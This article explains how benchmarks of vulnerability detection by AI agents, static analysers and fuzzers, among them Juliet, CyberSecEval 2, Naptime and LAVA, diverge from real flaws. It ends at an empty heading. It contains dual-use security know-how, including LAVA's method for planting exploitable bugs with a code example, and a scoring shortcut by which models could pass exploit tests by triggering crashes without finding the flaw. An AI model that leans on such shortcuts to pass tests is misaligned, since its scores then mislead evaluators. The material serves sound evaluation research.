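# How benchmarks of AI vulnerability finding differ from the flaws practitioners see

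## What a security finding is and how a benchmark scores a detector

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do harm, for example to read private data, crash a service or run code on someone else's machine. Security researchers have long looked for these flaws by hand and with automated tools, and since about 2024 AI systems have done a growing share of this work. To compare these systems, researchers run them on a benchmark, which is a collection of code samples, each labeled as vulnerable or not. The score measures how well a system's answers match the labels.

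Software maintainers get reports about their own code with no label attached, and have to work out whether each one is true and whether it matters. A detector can do well on a benchmark and still send maintainers mostly false or unimportant reports. How much its score can differ from its usefulness to maintainers depends a good deal on the benchmark's design.

### One flaw and its paper trail

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and "a CVE" can mean a single entry or its identifier. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a standard list of weakness types, such as the out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 40,000 CVEs were published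 in 2024. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models have achieved in vulnerability research, found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026.

Developers record a program's history as a series of commits, each one a change to the code. A fix commit is one that repairs a vulnerability.

An example from curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet, has all three. The project's advisory, *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), describes a flaw in how the library handled cookies. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Under certain conditions, the library read past the end of a one-byte block of memory while comparing two paths. This either caused a crash or, if the neighbouring memory held the right bytes, let an insecure site overwrite a cookie that a secure site had set. The maintainers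 classified the flaw as CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read), identified the commit that had introduced it, and shipped the fix in version 8.16.0 on 10 September. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote the patch and linked the fix commit in the public announcement (Stenberg, 2025).

Even a flaw this well documented is hard to label. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, has two records of it with different severity ratings. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-9086* gives curl's own rating, Low. The maintainers chose it because an attacker needs control of the insecure site or the connection, and cannot choose what lies in the neighbouring memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025) gives 7.5, or High, on CVSS, the common numerical scale for severity. That score is based on the attack being simple and the possible crash being serious. According to the advisory, the flaw is a vulnerability in the library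 but not in the curl command-line tool, although an attacker can trick the tool into the same mistake.

### The detectors

The comparisons cover five kinds of detector. A static analyser checks source code against expert-written rules without running it. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and monitors it for crashes. A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled code to sort functions into vulnerable and benign. A language model on its own answers a question about a piece of code it is given. An agent is a language model in a harness, meaning the tools, instructions and control program that let it open files, run the software and try again when an attempt fails.

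Fuzzers and static analysers can produce large numbers of candidate bugs, but many are false. Lbath and colleagues say this is why human experts kept doing the checking, proof and repair for so long. Fuzzers also miss bugs that their inputs don't trigger.

Most research on language models has treated vulnerability detection as classification. In the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, the model usually decides whether code is vulnerable, whether it has one particular weakness, or which of several weaknesses it has. An agent instead writes a report that identifies a place in the code, sometimes with a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that triggers the flaw when run. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by November 2026 agents had found and validated vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Classifying isolated functions therefore tests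 only a small part of what the strongest systems now do.

### From report to fix

A finding is a report from a person or tool that a piece of software has a vulnerability. Triage is deciding whether the finding is real, new and worth fixing. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a post on Daniel Stenberg's blog, describes curl's triage process stage by stage.

At that time, reporters filed privately on HackerOne, a website for vulnerability reports, and three or four reports arrived each week. A team of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within the hour. They then spent hours to several days on each report, asking the reporter questions and running any code included. They dismissed most reports quickly and moved some to the public tracker as ordinary bugs. For the remaining small fraction, they agreed on a severity with the reporter, worked out a patch, wrote an advisory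 and assigned a CVE, usually in time for the next scheduled release. Of about eighty vulnerabilities the team confirmed over about five years, two were rated above Medium severity.

For flaws of Low or Medium severity, the curl team put the fix in the public repository without mentioning security. A script that builds a dataset by searching curl's commit messages for words like "vulnerability" will miss those fixes, but the advisory for each flaw identifies its fix.

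The volume of reports forced curl to change its reporting process. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked reporters to file anything of Low or Medium severity publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Scrutinize our assessments* and neighbouring posts on daniel.haxx.se. Maintainers tag each issue for assessment, then mark it as Low, Medium or not a vulnerability. Anyone may dispute their assessment.

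A report from shortly before the change shows how quickly a team can triage a good finding. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner, reported a use-after-free, a fault in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. She supplied a complete environment for reproducing it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it High, and moved the next release forward to 14 October (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

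Most reports fare worse. Some are false because the code does not do what the reporter thinks it does. Some are true but repeat a known issue, and daniel.haxx.se's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* warns that the maintainers may already have seen the same one seven times. Others describe a fault that no attacker could reach in practice. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* excludes flaws that cannot occur on existing hardware, flaws in test code, and flaws in experimental features that are off by default. It usually also excludes flaws that appear only when an application uses the library against its documentation. Stenberg thinks AI models are especially prone to reporting unreachable faults, because they construct sequences of options that produce unexpected results but that hardly anyone would use.

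Reports of documented behaviour are also commonly rejected. For example, curl supports some weak encryption algorithms for users who explicitly ask for them, so a report of that support is not accepted as a vulnerability. Other faults are real and reachable but too minor to qualify, such as small memory leaks, loops that waste processor time but eventually stop, and most cases in which a malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* describes a week in which seven reports came in and one proved to be a vulnerability. He called the general quality of reports high, but found that reporters still tended to send him plain bugs and, in several recent cases, reports of unclear documentation.

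A benchmark with yes-or-no labels can be used to identify false reports but not duplicates. If its builders counted every crash as a vulnerability, a detector also gets full credit for findings that curl's team would classify as bugs, not vulnerabilities.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Scoring starts from a count of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable sample that the detector reports, and a false negative (FN) is a vulnerable sample that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a benign sample that it reports, and a true negative (TN) is a benign sample that it leaves alone. The usual measures follow:

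- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported findings that are real
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real vulnerabilities that the detector reports
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign samples that the detector reports
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall both are
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all samples

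People sometimes say "false-positive rate" when they mean the share of reports that turn out to be false. That share is one minus precision, and it can be very different from the false-positive rate.

A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, tested on 100 vulnerable and 100 benign functions, reports 90 vulnerable functions and 10 benign ones, so its precision is 90%. If only one function in 34 is vulnerable, its precision falls to about 21%, even though its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed. There are now 33 benign functions for every vulnerable one, so the detector makes on average 0.9 correct reports and 3.3 false alarms per vulnerable function, which gives a precision of 0.9 / 4.2.

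PrimeVul, a dataset of functions from real projects, contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, so about one in 34 is vulnerable (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*). On the whole dataset, the same detector would make about 6,270 correct reports and 22,880 false ones.

The share of samples that are vulnerable is the base rate. Writing it as b, the general relation is:

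precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

For the detector in the example, that gives:

| Base rate | False alarms per vulnerable function | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 50% | 64% | 90% |
| 1 in 34 | 3.3 | 21% | 35% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 90% |

Accuracy does not change, which makes it close to useless here. A program that never reported anything would be right about 33 functions in 34, for an accuracy of 97%. With one function in 34 vulnerable, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.3% to return to 90% precision at the same recall.

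Nobody has a full list of a live project's vulnerabilities, so it is hard to say which row applies to it. Lbath and colleagues faced the same problem when they graded AI systems on real software. They measured precision because a maintainer or reviewer can check every result a system delivers, while the flaws it missed are unknown. A benchmark can therefore provide recall, which field reports mostly cannot, but only for the flaws its builders knew about.

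### Three ways for a dataset to be unrealistic

An unrealistic base rate is a problem with what Nong and colleagues call distribution, which is whether vulnerable code is as rare in the dataset as it is where people use the detector. They distinguish distribution from provenance and context. Provenance is where the flaw came from, such as whether a programmer wrote it by mistake, a tool inserted it into working code, or a generator produced the whole program. Context is how much of the surrounding software comes with the sample, including the code that calls it and the build settings.

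An example from the same survey shows why context matters. A short function reads a length from its input and copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer. Any length over 64 overruns the buffer, and the fix is a check that rejects it. Seen alone, the function is wrong, but an attacker can't exploit it if every caller already rejects long inputs. A dataset that keeps only the function omits the code that would show whether they do, so a label on the function is only somebody's judgement. A patch is better evidence, since a developer with the right to change the code thought it needed changing. An input that overruns the buffer demonstrates the fault, at least in the environment where somebody ran it.

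A dataset can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Big-Vul, which is mined from fix commits, has sound provenance because every sample comes from a real CVE in a real project, but it cuts each sample down to a single function.

Nong and colleagues developed this scheme by surveying the data. They collected 1,522 papers, most of them from 2016 to 2026, and coded 111 in depth against a fixed form. A language model drafted each entry, every positive grade needed a word-for-word quotation from the paper, and the authors checked all the entries. Of the 111 papers, 93 contributed a dataset; 49 of these datasets serve detection, and others deal with areas such as repair or the behaviour of coding agents. The authors chose some papers for their influence and others because they were rare of their kind, so these counts describe the selection and are weak evidence of proportions in the whole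 field.

The survey grades 35 of the datasets as mined, 25 as real-world, 18 as synthetic and 14 as injected, and leaves one ungraded. Mined datasets contain real flaws that the builders cut down to a function or file, or that have imperfect labels. Real-world datasets contain real flaws in their full context, and 16 of the 25 consist of runnable tests or exploits. Only one of the 41 datasets of code samples, which supply most of the material for detection, is graded real-world.

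That last figure sounds worse than it is, as the authors acknowledge, because their rule bars any dataset of single functions from the top grade, however genuine its flaws. Twenty of the 41 draw on real projects or CVEs, three keep the code in the unit people deploy, and two do both. So about half have authentic flaws, but nearly all lack context.

Benchmark builders have used five main constructions, roughly in this order, with the older ones staying in use as newer ones appeared:

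1. Template-generated tests: small programs that a generator produces by filling a fixed pattern, with the flaw written in on purpose.
2. Injected bugs: flaws that a person or tool adds on purpose to a program that already existed.
3. Mined datasets: samples and labels that a script takes from fix commits.
4. Paired datasets: vulnerable samples, each matched with its repaired version.
5. Executable benchmarks: tasks that the scorer judges by building and running the software.

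## Test programs generated from templates, from Juliet to CyberSecEval 2

Researchers who write their own test programs know which flaws they put in, whereas nobody has a full list of the flaws in a live project. In 2005 Kratkiewicz and Lippmann published 291 small C programs for testing buffer-overflow detectors. Each came in four versions, three that wrote outside a buffer by a small, moderate or large amount and one that was repaired. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software later extended the idea to many more weaknesses and used a generator to write the programs. Its suite, Juliet, is the largest synthetic one in SARD (Software Assurance Reference Dataset), a collection of test programs maintained by NIST, the US standards agency. The NIST team that runs public trials of static analysers gives this history in *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis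 Tool Expositions*.

### How a generator builds a suite

As the Center explained at AppSec USA (2011), each of its test cases has one flawed construct, labelled "bad", and at least one "good" construct that fixes it. A made-up case in the same style, for division by zero, could look like this:

```c
void CWE369_Divide_by_Zero_bad(void)
{
    int data = 0;
    /* POTENTIAL FLAW: data may be zero */
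    printf("%d\n", 100 / data);
}

void CWE369_Divide_by_Zero_good(void)
{
    int data = 0;
    /* FIX: check data before dividing */
    if (data != 0)
        printf("%d\n", 100 / data);
}
```

The generator writes the same flaw into different code structures. In one variant, the division sits behind a condition that is always true. In others, the zero first passes through a loop, a second function or another file. A tool has to follow more code to find the flaw in these variants. Ten flaws and twenty variants give 200 test cases, each with a flawed and a sound version, and nobody has to inspect them to label them.

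The OWASP Benchmark, from a non-profit group that works on web security, applies the same method to web applications. Version 1.2 has 2,740 test cases, each a small piece of a Java web application that either contains a flaw, such as a database query an attacker can alter, or only appears to.

Juliet is much larger. Version 1.0 had about 60,000 cases in 177 CWE categories. Version 1.2 corrected several errors and covered more categories. NIST used most of it, almost 90,000 cases in C, C++ and Java, for its fifth trial of static analysers. The current version is 1.3, and recent papers still give the suite's size as over 80,000 cases.

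The suite comes with a manifest, a file that lists the place and type of each intended error, so a script can do most of the scoring. But two tools may report the same error under different CWE categories or at different lines. The scoring programs therefore relied on rules of thumb and approximate matching, a NIST organiser explains in a mailing-list post, *Tools used to compare static analysis results*. The labels also cover only the flaws the builders meant to include, and *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) reports that both Juliet and a similar suite from Toyota have needed corrections.

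The Center and NIST wanted to learn which weaknesses a static analyser can detect at all, and template suites are still good for that. With thousands of cases per tool, a difference between two tools is unlikely to be due to chance. Because every intended flaw is known, the scorer can also count misses. A developer who adds a rule for a new weakness can check in minutes whether the rule works on the simplest examples.

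### Clues, missing code and siblings

Juliet's file names begin with the weakness, as in CWE89_SQL_Injection. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point out that a language model can get the category from the name without analysing the code, and they report similar patterns in the OWASP Benchmark. A Juliet case contains both flawed and sound code, and the file name doesn't show which is which, but function names and comments like those in the example above do.

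Static analysers follow a program's logic and ignore function names such as "bad", so these clues did little harm when only static analysers were being tested. Korda and Evron did not measure how much the clues raise a language model's score. They avoided such test suites, partly because the suites were probably in the models' training data, and tested OpenAnt, their system for finding vulnerabilities with language models, on eight open-source projects.

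A tester can rename the functions and delete the comments, but the test programs are still tiny. Kashyap and colleagues converted 55 Juliet cases, each from a different CWE category, into snippets to insert into real programs. The snippets averaged fewer than eight lines. In code that short, a mistake and its cause are usually close together.

Another example shows what happens when they are further apart. It starts from a test in the Clang Static Analyzer's own collection, which is used to check this free tool for C and C++. The test is a short function that sets a pointer to null, so that it refers to no memory, and copies data to it in the next statement. The analyser reports this mistake. Kashyap and colleagues then put the same copy operation into grep, a text-search program of about 12,000 lines, at a point where one of grep's own pointers was null for some inputs. The analyser missed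 it. This is a single case, but it shows that a tool can have a working rule for a mistake and still miss it in a normal program.

The conversion from Juliet was automatic, which was possible because the cases all have the same structure. That uniformity is a serious problem for a trained classifier. Suppose a suite has twenty variants of each flaw, and researchers randomly choose 80% of the programs for training and use the rest for testing. On average, about fifteen of the other nineteen variants of a test program will be in the training set. A classifier can then get a high score by recognising patterns it has already seen, and nobody can tell from the score how it would do on code that a person wrote. Researchers can remove the closest matches by keeping all variants of a flaw on the same side of the split, but the test programs will still share the generator's style with the training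 programs.

### How the mix of weaknesses changes the ranking

The builder of a generator chooses how many test cases it produces for each weakness, and that number need not reflect how often programmers make the mistake. This choice heavily affects the overall score, because tools perform much better on some weaknesses than on others.

In 2020 Nong and Cai, in *A Preliminary Study on Open-Source Memory Vulnerability Detectors*, measured five tools on 520 small C and C++ programs, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. The programs came from an artificial suite that Shiraishi and colleagues had built for testing static analysers. Recall in a single category ranged from 0% to 100%. Three of the tools were Valgrind, which watches a program's memory use as it runs; AddressSanitizer, which adds memory checks when a program is compiled; and CBMC, which analyses the code without running it.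 Their recall in five of the fourteen categories, and overall, was:

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs | Valgrind | AddressSanitizer | CBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access before the start of a buffer allocated at run time | 39 | 92% | 62% | 100% |
| Access past the end of a fixed-size buffer | 54 | 4% | 91% | 100% |
| Stack overflow | 7 | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Data overflow | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Freeing a null pointer | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
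| All fourteen categories | 260 | 45% | 64% | 78% |

Overall, AddressSanitizer is well ahead of Valgrind. Its lead comes from two categories of error in fixed-size buffers, which together make up about a quarter of the vulnerable programs. Without them, Valgrind's recall would be 60% and AddressSanitizer's 57%, so the ranking of the two tools depends on how many of these programs the benchmark includes.

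In the row for null pointers, the benchmark counts fourteen misses against a tool that ignores the freeing of a null pointer, but the tool is arguably right because freeing one does nothing in C. Precision was 100% for nearly every tool and category, but this is less informative than it looks because Nong and Cai gave a tool that score even where it had found nothing.

### Static analysers on synthetic and real code

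Template suites may not inflate every tool's score equally, so the tool with the highest score may not be the best. Nong's *An empirical study of memory vulnerability detection techniques* compared the artificial suite with a second one that came partly from real software. The best F1 score was 87% on the first and 72% on the second. *Evaluating and comparing memory error vulnerability detectors* (2021), a later journal article on five detectors, used suites of 520 and 474 programs and also found noticeably different results on each. Its case studies found that deep loops, recursion and deeply nested linked lists often hindered the tools. According to the survey of vulnerability data by Nong and colleagues, detector rankings inverted between suites, so someone choosing a tool by its score on one could pick a poor performer on the other.

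NIST has made the most direct comparison. In its Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), NIST supplies programs, tool makers run their own tools on them, and NIST analyses the reports. The organisers wanted test cases with three properties: realistic code, enough flaws for reliable statistics, and full knowledge of where the flaws are. For the fifth exposition, SATE V, they could get only two at a time, so they used three sets of tests:

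- Production software, in which the flaws are mostly unknown. For C and C++ these were the telephone system Asterisk, with over 500,000 lines, and the network analyser Wireshark, with over two million.
- Older versions of the same two programs with flaws from the CVE catalogue, alongside later versions in which developers had fixed them. The organisers had to locate each flaw by hand, so there were few of them.
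- Juliet, which has plenty of known flaws but no realistic code.

Precision, a common measure, was nearly useless on Juliet. The suite has about as many flawed sites as sound ones, so a tool that reported every site would have a precision of 50%, and the tools' precision scores were all similar. The organisers therefore added a measure they called discrimination. A tool gets credit for reporting a flawed case only if it does not report the matching sound case, so a tool that reports everything scores zero. The eight tools' discrimination scores ranged from 45% to 93%.

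Their recall on Juliet was low. Even counting only the weakness types each tool could report, seven of the eight found 25% or less of the flaws. The eighth found 56%, but it covered only 9% of the weakness types in the suite, so a buyer who looked only at recall would have unknowingly picked the tool with the narrowest range. The tool with the widest range covered 42% of the types and found 25% of the flaws in them.

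*Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* reports that recall was generally higher on Juliet than on the flaws from the CVE catalogue, though one tool did better on the CVE flaws. Precision was higher on Juliet than on the production software. The SATE V organisers had no full list of flaws for the production software, so they reviewed a random sample of 879 warnings by hand, classifying each as a security problem, an ordinary quality problem, true but insignificant, false, or impossible to decide. They suggested that Juliet's simpler code might explain the better scores. There were too few CVE flaws for firm statistics, so SATE V is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

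*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C/C++ Analyzers* uses a larger sample of real flaws, 192 vulnerabilities from validated CVE reports. They came from 27 open-source projects with 1.15 million lines of code in total. The study ran six analysers, one of them commercial, and each missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining analysers reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but flagged 15 percentage points more of the functions. Most tools in SATE V had low recall on template-generated tests as well, so the paper's contrast between its results and earlier studies, in which static analysers performed well on synthetic bugs, looks too simple. A tool's score depends on which weaknesses the suite includes and whether the tool looks for them.

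In *Report on the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) IV*, which covers the exposition before that one, Okun, Delaitre and Black (2013) valued Juliet as a rich source of data for automatic analysis, and the CVE programs as examples of exploitable flaws found in practice. For the sixth exposition, NIST's organisers tried to get all three properties at once by adding flaws to real programs.

### Random generation for language models

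Template-generated tests returned in 2024, this time because researchers worried that language models might have memorised existing tests. A model that solves a well-known test may have seen the answer in its training data, a problem that newly generated programs avoid.

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, used this approach. One part measured whether a model could exploit a flaw in a program of about 100 lines. For each test, a generator produced the program and an input known to trigger the flaw, so every test had a solution. The model did not see this input. The generator also chose many names and target values at random, so no file name or comment revealed the answer.

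The model had to supply an input, and the scorer ran the program to see what happened. There were four groups of tests:

| Group | Languages | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Find text that satisfies a list of conditions | JavaScript, C, Python | Share of conditions met, 1.0 for all |
| Alter a database through a flawed query | Python with SQLite | 1 or 0 |
| Basic buffer overflow | C | 0.5 for a partial solution, 1.0 for a full one |
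| Other memory errors | C, C++ | 1 or 0 |

Most models scored zero on the database tests, where GPT-4 did best with 20%. Most also scored zero on the buffer-overflow tests. Models that were better at general programming did better on these tests too. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in this field.

### How much of the score came from the harness

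Later that year Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, argued that the tests were unrealistically hard. A model received the whole source file and had to give one answer in a fixed format. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right. Human researchers make a guess, test it and revise it, and few would find many vulnerabilities under those rules.

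Glazunov and Brand had been building a harness called Naptime since mid-2023. It gave a model a code browser, a Python environment for calculations and a debugger for watching the program run. When the model reported a solution, a separate controller checked it. Naptime could also make several independent attempts at a task, each of up to 16 steps, and count the task as solved if any of them passed.

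With this harness, the top score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on the "advanced memory corruption" tests from 0.24 to 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo set both new records, but the headline figures combine several changes. Besides the harness, Naptime had up to 20 attempts at each task. For the memory-corruption tests, Glazunov and Brand also compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, which makes a memory error show up as a crash more reliably. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo allow a rough separation:

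| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| With AddressSanitizer, 1 attempt | not run | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts* | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

*With AddressSanitizer in the two memory-corruption columns.

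The harness accounts for most of the gain on the buffer-overflow tests, since a single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71 and twenty attempts without it scored 0.20. Those twenty attempts produced only partial solutions, worth half a point each, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts the model made. The tests depend on exact lengths and numbers, which a model can calculate far more reliably in Python than without running code.

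On the memory-corruption tests, AddressSanitizer alone doubled the score for one attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32, with the same model and prompt. Naptime then added only 0.04. Naptime gained its large advantage from repeated attempts, which raised its score much more than the original prompt's. Counting the best of twenty attempts is reasonable here because a program checks each one, so no person has to read the failures.

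Glazunov and Brand also found a mistake in the tests. Random generation had prevented memorisation, but it had also copied the same flawed helper function into many of the programs. This function deliberately stopped the program whenever it met an unexpected character. The scorer counted any crash as a success, so a model could pass by supplying such a character without finding the memory error. Once they removed this check, GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, while that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which put Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place.

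The wording of the prompt also affected scores. The original instructions for the buffer-overflow tests never mentioned that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 with Naptime. A score near zero on CyberSecEval 2 therefore showed only how one model performed with one prompt and no tools, and it could not support a conclusion about what language models could do.

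A perfect score did not support the opposite conclusion either. Glazunov and Brand thought these tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every generated test contains a bug that the model can reach through the program's ordinary input. In a large program, much of the work is deciding where to look and finding out what an attacker can control. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the tests to running a fuzzer on one small part of a program that a human reviewer has picked out.

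Glazunov and Brand had designed the harness for real software, so some of its features were of little use on a 100-line program. Its code browser, for example, could look up where a large project defined or used a function. They and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Naptime into Big Sleep, the agent that reported the cookie flaw in curl in August 2025.

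## Bugs injected into working programs

In 2016, researchers had very little realistic code with known bugs on which to test a bug finder. One team had needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-documented buffer overflows from real programs, each with an input that triggered it. Public bugs also lose their value as tests, because tool makers can tune their tools to find them. *LAVA* (Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, therefore proposed automatically planting large numbers of bugs in existing programs.

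The bugs were meant to be easy to produce, to occur at every stage of a program's run and to sit among ordinary code. Each had to come with an input that triggered it, as proof of the vulnerability. Nearly all other inputs had to leave it untriggered, since otherwise anyone could find it just by running the program.

*EvilCoder* (2020), which Pewny and Holz first presented in 2016, had the same goal as LAVA, but it turns sound code into vulnerable code instead of adding a new flaw. Kashyap and colleagues point out that EvilCoder's bugs aren't guaranteed to be real, so a detector that "misses" one may be correct. LAVA became far more widely used.

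### How LAVA plants a bug

Many input files contain bytes that a program reads but barely uses. LAVA makes a memory error depend on them, in five steps:

1. It tags every byte of a sample input and follows the tags while the program runs, which reveals which variables come from which bytes.
2. It picks out bytes that the program has hardly altered and has rarely or never used to make a decision. Changing them does not send the program down a different path.
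3. It looks for a later point in the same run where the program accesses memory, such as a call that copies data.
4. It rewrites the source code so that the unused bytes shift the memory address, but only if they equal a fixed value.
5. It compiles the program and runs it on a copy of the sample input that contains this value. If the program crashes as it would after a buffer overflow, LAVA keeps the bug.

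A simplified version of the paper's own example looks like this, where `b` holds four unused input bytes:

```c
/* before */
memcpy(dest, src, n);

/* after */
memcpy(dest + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, src, n);
```

In C, a comparison equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The address therefore changes only when `b` holds the code for the letters "lava". A fuzzer that tries random values for the four bytes of `b` has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting the right one on each try.

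Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and between 10% and 53% of them worked. The largest program was tshark, the command-line version of Wireshark, where LAVA found more than 1.2 million candidates using a single sample input.

The LAVA-M benchmark consists of four small Linux utilities with 2,265 bugs injected into them. Two tools were run for five hours on each utility. One was a fuzzer, and the other used symbolic execution, which solves equations to work out what input would take the program to a given line. Together they found 41 bugs. NYU Tandon's press release *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* reported this as many popular bug finders detecting "merely 2 percent" of vulnerabilities.

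The paper tested only two tools, and the low percentage comes mostly from one utility. `who`, which lists the users logged in to a computer, contains 2,136 of the 2,265 bugs, and the tools found 18 of the bugs in it. In the other three utilities, they found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%.

### Programs written by experts, and old bugs put back

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between autonomous systems that look for vulnerabilities. Security experts wrote small programs with deliberate flaws for the contest and supplied inputs to trigger them. The collection has 131 programs and 590 bugs. Experts can write many kinds of flaw that LAVA can't inject, but their programs are much smaller and simpler than normal software. For its later AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA had flaws planted in existing software.

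In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) used real bugs instead. They took 118 bugs that developers had already fixed in seven widely used open-source projects and put them back into the current versions by undoing the relevant lines of each fix. For each bug, they added a small check that records when a run reaches the faulty code and when the conditions for the fault are met. A scorer can therefore count bugs directly, without guessing which crashes have the same cause.

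This took a lot of manual work. About a third of the fixes affected more than one block of code, and Hazimeh and colleagues often relied on discussions in the bug reports to understand what had gone wrong. They rejected full automation because they expected it to produce fewer and worse bugs. The work was still manageable enough that two undergraduates with no background in software security added over 60 bugs in one semester.

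Magma's old bugs may no longer work in new code. In 2020, only 45% of them had a proof of vulnerability. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) describe an update for which 57 of Magma's 138 bugs no longer fitted the newer code. They repaired most of these and dropped 11 bugs, leaving 127. In 24-hour tests, three fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 and triggered 43. If no fuzzer has ever triggered a bug and nobody has a proof for it, a miss may mean that the bug is hard to find or that it no longer exists.

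### Injected bugs compared with 80 real ones

Geng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, measured how far artificial bugs differ from real ones. They examined three artificial collections: LAVA-M, the Cyber Grand Challenge programs and Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding contest whose organisers mostly used newer versions of LAVA. For comparison, they took 80 real memory-corruption flaws in 40 products from the CVE catalogue, reproduced them, and traced by hand what an input had to do to trigger each one.

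| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Cyber Grand Challenge | Real CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs examined | 587 | 1,963 | 119 | 80 |
| Comparisons with a fixed 32-bit integer | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Comparisons with a single character | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Input transformed on the way to the flaw | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |
| Average complexity of the code | 8.6 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 |

The comparisons are the checks an input must pass to reach the flaw. In the sets of injected bugs, nearly all test for one exact 32-bit number. In real programs, about half test a single character, which has only 256 possible values if it is one byte long.

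The transformation row covers arithmetic, conversions and similar operations. LAVA picks bytes that the program has hardly changed, so a tool can often copy the required number straight from the code into the input. Copying doesn't work for a flaw in the image library libpng that Magma includes. The program divides by a number it calculates from the image's width, and for one width the calculation overflows and gives zero. That width appears nowhere in the code. Only three of the seven fuzzers that Hazimeh and colleagues tested triggered the flaw.

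The last row is a count based on branches in the code, where higher means more complex. The Cyber Grand Challenge has the most realistic bugs of the three artificial sets and the simplest code.

Once an input passes the last comparison, it only has to reach the faulty line to trigger a LAVA bug. Real memory errors usually require a further condition. Geng and colleagues cite CVE-2009-2286, in which a program copies text into a buffer with room for 128 characters. If the text is short, the code runs harmlessly. Similarly, a use-after-free occurs only if the program has already freed the memory. A tool that is good at reaching new code but poor at creating such conditions would score too high on LAVA-M.

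The kinds of flaw differ too. LAVA-M and Rode0day contain only buffer overflows, in Geng and colleagues' classification. The Cyber Grand Challenge has more variety but different proportions: buffer overflows and out-of-bounds writes together make up about 50% of its bugs, against 80% of the entries in the five most common memory-corruption categories of the CVE catalogue. (I.e. the experts wrote relatively more out-of-bounds reads and null-pointer errors.)

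Geng and colleagues then altered LAVA-M's version of `base64`, a small encoding utility, to see whether these differences affect a score. They ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on each version five times for five hours. When they changed the comparisons to a realistic mix, AFL found many more crashes. When they added transformations but kept the old comparisons, it found none, but it had found so few in the original that the difference was not statistically significant. With both changes, it found fewer crashes than with the realistic comparisons alone, but significantly more than in the original. The original LAVA-M bugs were therefore harder for AFL than more realistic ones, though this was one fuzzer on one small program, and a count of crashes can include the same bug several times.

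That could make AFL look worse than it is. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which Angora, a newer fuzzer, detected almost all of LAVA's injected bugs and AFL did worse. On some real vulnerabilities, however, AFL found more than Angora in 24-hour tests repeated eight times.

### Why the same bugs can be too hard and too easy

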